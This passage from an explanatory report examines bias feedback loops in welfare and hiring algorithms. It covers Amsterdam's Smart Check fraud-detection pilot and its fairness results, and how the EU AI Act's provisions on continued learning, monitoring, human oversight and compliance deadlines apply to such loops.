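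Some of the 17 assumptions need more work before anyone could use them as indicators. "Normal workload" needs a number. Another assumption is that the system always classifies people correctly, which no real system could do, so a useful version would specify an acceptable error rate for each group.

There is also almost no evidence yet that the programme works in a welfare agency. Enbergs invited 16 people to evaluate the proposals, but only two took part. Both were researchers, and nobody from public administration attended. In a one-hour online session, which included an introduction of about 20 minutes, they sorted the proposals by likely impact and ease of implementation. They thought organisational changes had more potential than technical ones but would be harder to make, and they considered leading indicators fairly feasible. Enbergs acknowledges that two opinions cannot establish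 whether the proposals are useful and calls for studies in real organisations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Developers often try to correct a model's bias before launch. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, suggests that the correction may not last. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the tool used 15 data points and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of its investigations, and avoid bias.

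For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own data. The city's fraud model had learned from past investigations. More than half of the applications in its training data were labelled as worth investigating, although staff flagged only about 7% of people under the old process.

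The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These were the results by nationality before any correction.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
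| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row points in the opposite direction from the others, so the city had to decide which kind of fairness mattered most. It chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation could be distressing. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

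The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite for applications with nothing to investigate. Afterwards, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same share of wrong flags, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

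Amsterdam weighted nationalities differently to reduce a gap in the results. Unlike inverse-probability weights, these weights did not correct for how staff had originally chosen whom to investigate, so they could not supply information about the kinds of people staff had rarely examined.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, so that Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation found a problem barely changed. In late November, the city announced that it would shelve the tool.

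Lighthouse Reports thinks the city probably set the cut-off score too low, which would explain the extra investigations. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test, the correction may have gone too far, or chance may have played a part in such a short pilot. The city also could not compare the model with the old process over the same months, because the model had completely replaced that process. Sending a random share of applications through the old process would have allowed the comparison.

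The analysis is limited because privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. If groups have different true rates, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but a better model can sometimes reduce several kinds of bias together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict between definitions when it argues that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

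Smart Check shows that a model can pass a fairness test before launch and fail it soon afterwards. It does not show that a feedback loop reversed the bias, since three months is a short time for one to develop. The pilot was a useful control because the city measured errors by group and stopped when the results were poor.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, deals with feedback loops directly. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who can receive public benefits. In the Act, the "provider" is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

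Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, addresses feedback loops only in high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on the market or in use. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that this duty does not apply to systems that stop learning before release.

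That condition leaves out several of the loops in earlier cases.

| High-risk tool | Does Article 15(4) apply? |
|---|---|
| A model that updates itself after each case | Yes |
| A model that its provider retrains once a year | Unclear |
| An unchanging model that counts the results of its own earlier decisions | No |
| A fixed list, such as the UK's "suspect" nationalities | No |

Some fixed rules may fall outside the Act. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*, requires that the system "infers" how to produce its outputs. A simple list that staff update by hand would probably not qualify as an AI system. But rule-based software is not automatically exempt, because a 2026 amendment to the Act lists expert and knowledge-based systems as AI technologies.

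Periodic retraining is harder to classify. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats it as a possible form of continued learning, which would bring it under Article 15(4). A provider might argue that its model does not learn during use and that each retrained model is a new version. The loop could be the same either way, so a legal distinction based on when the software learns does not fit the problem well.

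Retraining does not necessarily lead to a new official assessment. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. A provider that plans annual retraining may therefore avoid a new assessment each year. The original assessment would then have to consider possible loops before use of the tool had produced any records.

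Other provisions fill part of this gap. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes Article 10(2)(f), which requires an examination of data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This wording could cover annual retraining, since it is not limited to systems that keep learning. But examining the data cannot reveal everything about a loop, especially if the data contain no outcomes for people the tool rejected.

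### Monitoring and human oversight under the Act

The duties to monitor a system and have people oversee it also apply whether or not it keeps learning. Under Article 72, providers must monitor high-risk systems after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions when monitoring a system, tell the provider about relevant problems, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. Deployers who control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

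These duties could reveal a loop in an unchanging model, but only if someone looks for one. A provider's instructions might tell a deployer to measure overall accuracy without mentioning gaps between groups. Monitoring could even help complete a loop. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that the periodic evaluations required by the Act may lead providers to retrain on more recent data. If those data come mostly from people the tool selected, retraining could reinforce the tool's mistakes. Random checks would make the evaluation much more informative.

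The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes human oversight as including the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, and awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify how much time overseers need for each case, though that time could determine whether they have a real chance to disagree.

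Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make certain decisions about them. This could make appeals more useful, because people can then mention the tool when they complain. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months of logs would be too little to investigate a loop that develops over several annual rounds of retraining.

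Measuring a gap between groups may also require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows more providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet strict conditions. It specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. It does not oblige these additional organisations to check for bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, even though a loop could widen the gap again.

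### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements in Articles 10, 14, 15 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

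The amendment did not postpone Article 72 in the same way, but in practice providers' monitoring duties also depend on the postponed rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amendment replaced plans for a compulsory monitoring template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. Providers will still need a monitoring system and plan, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

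If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the new rules start, the rules will generally apply to it only after a significant change to its design. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count, so a lender could argue that its old tool remains exempt even after retraining the model several times.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. An agency that retrains an existing tool every January could still do so four more times before that deadline.
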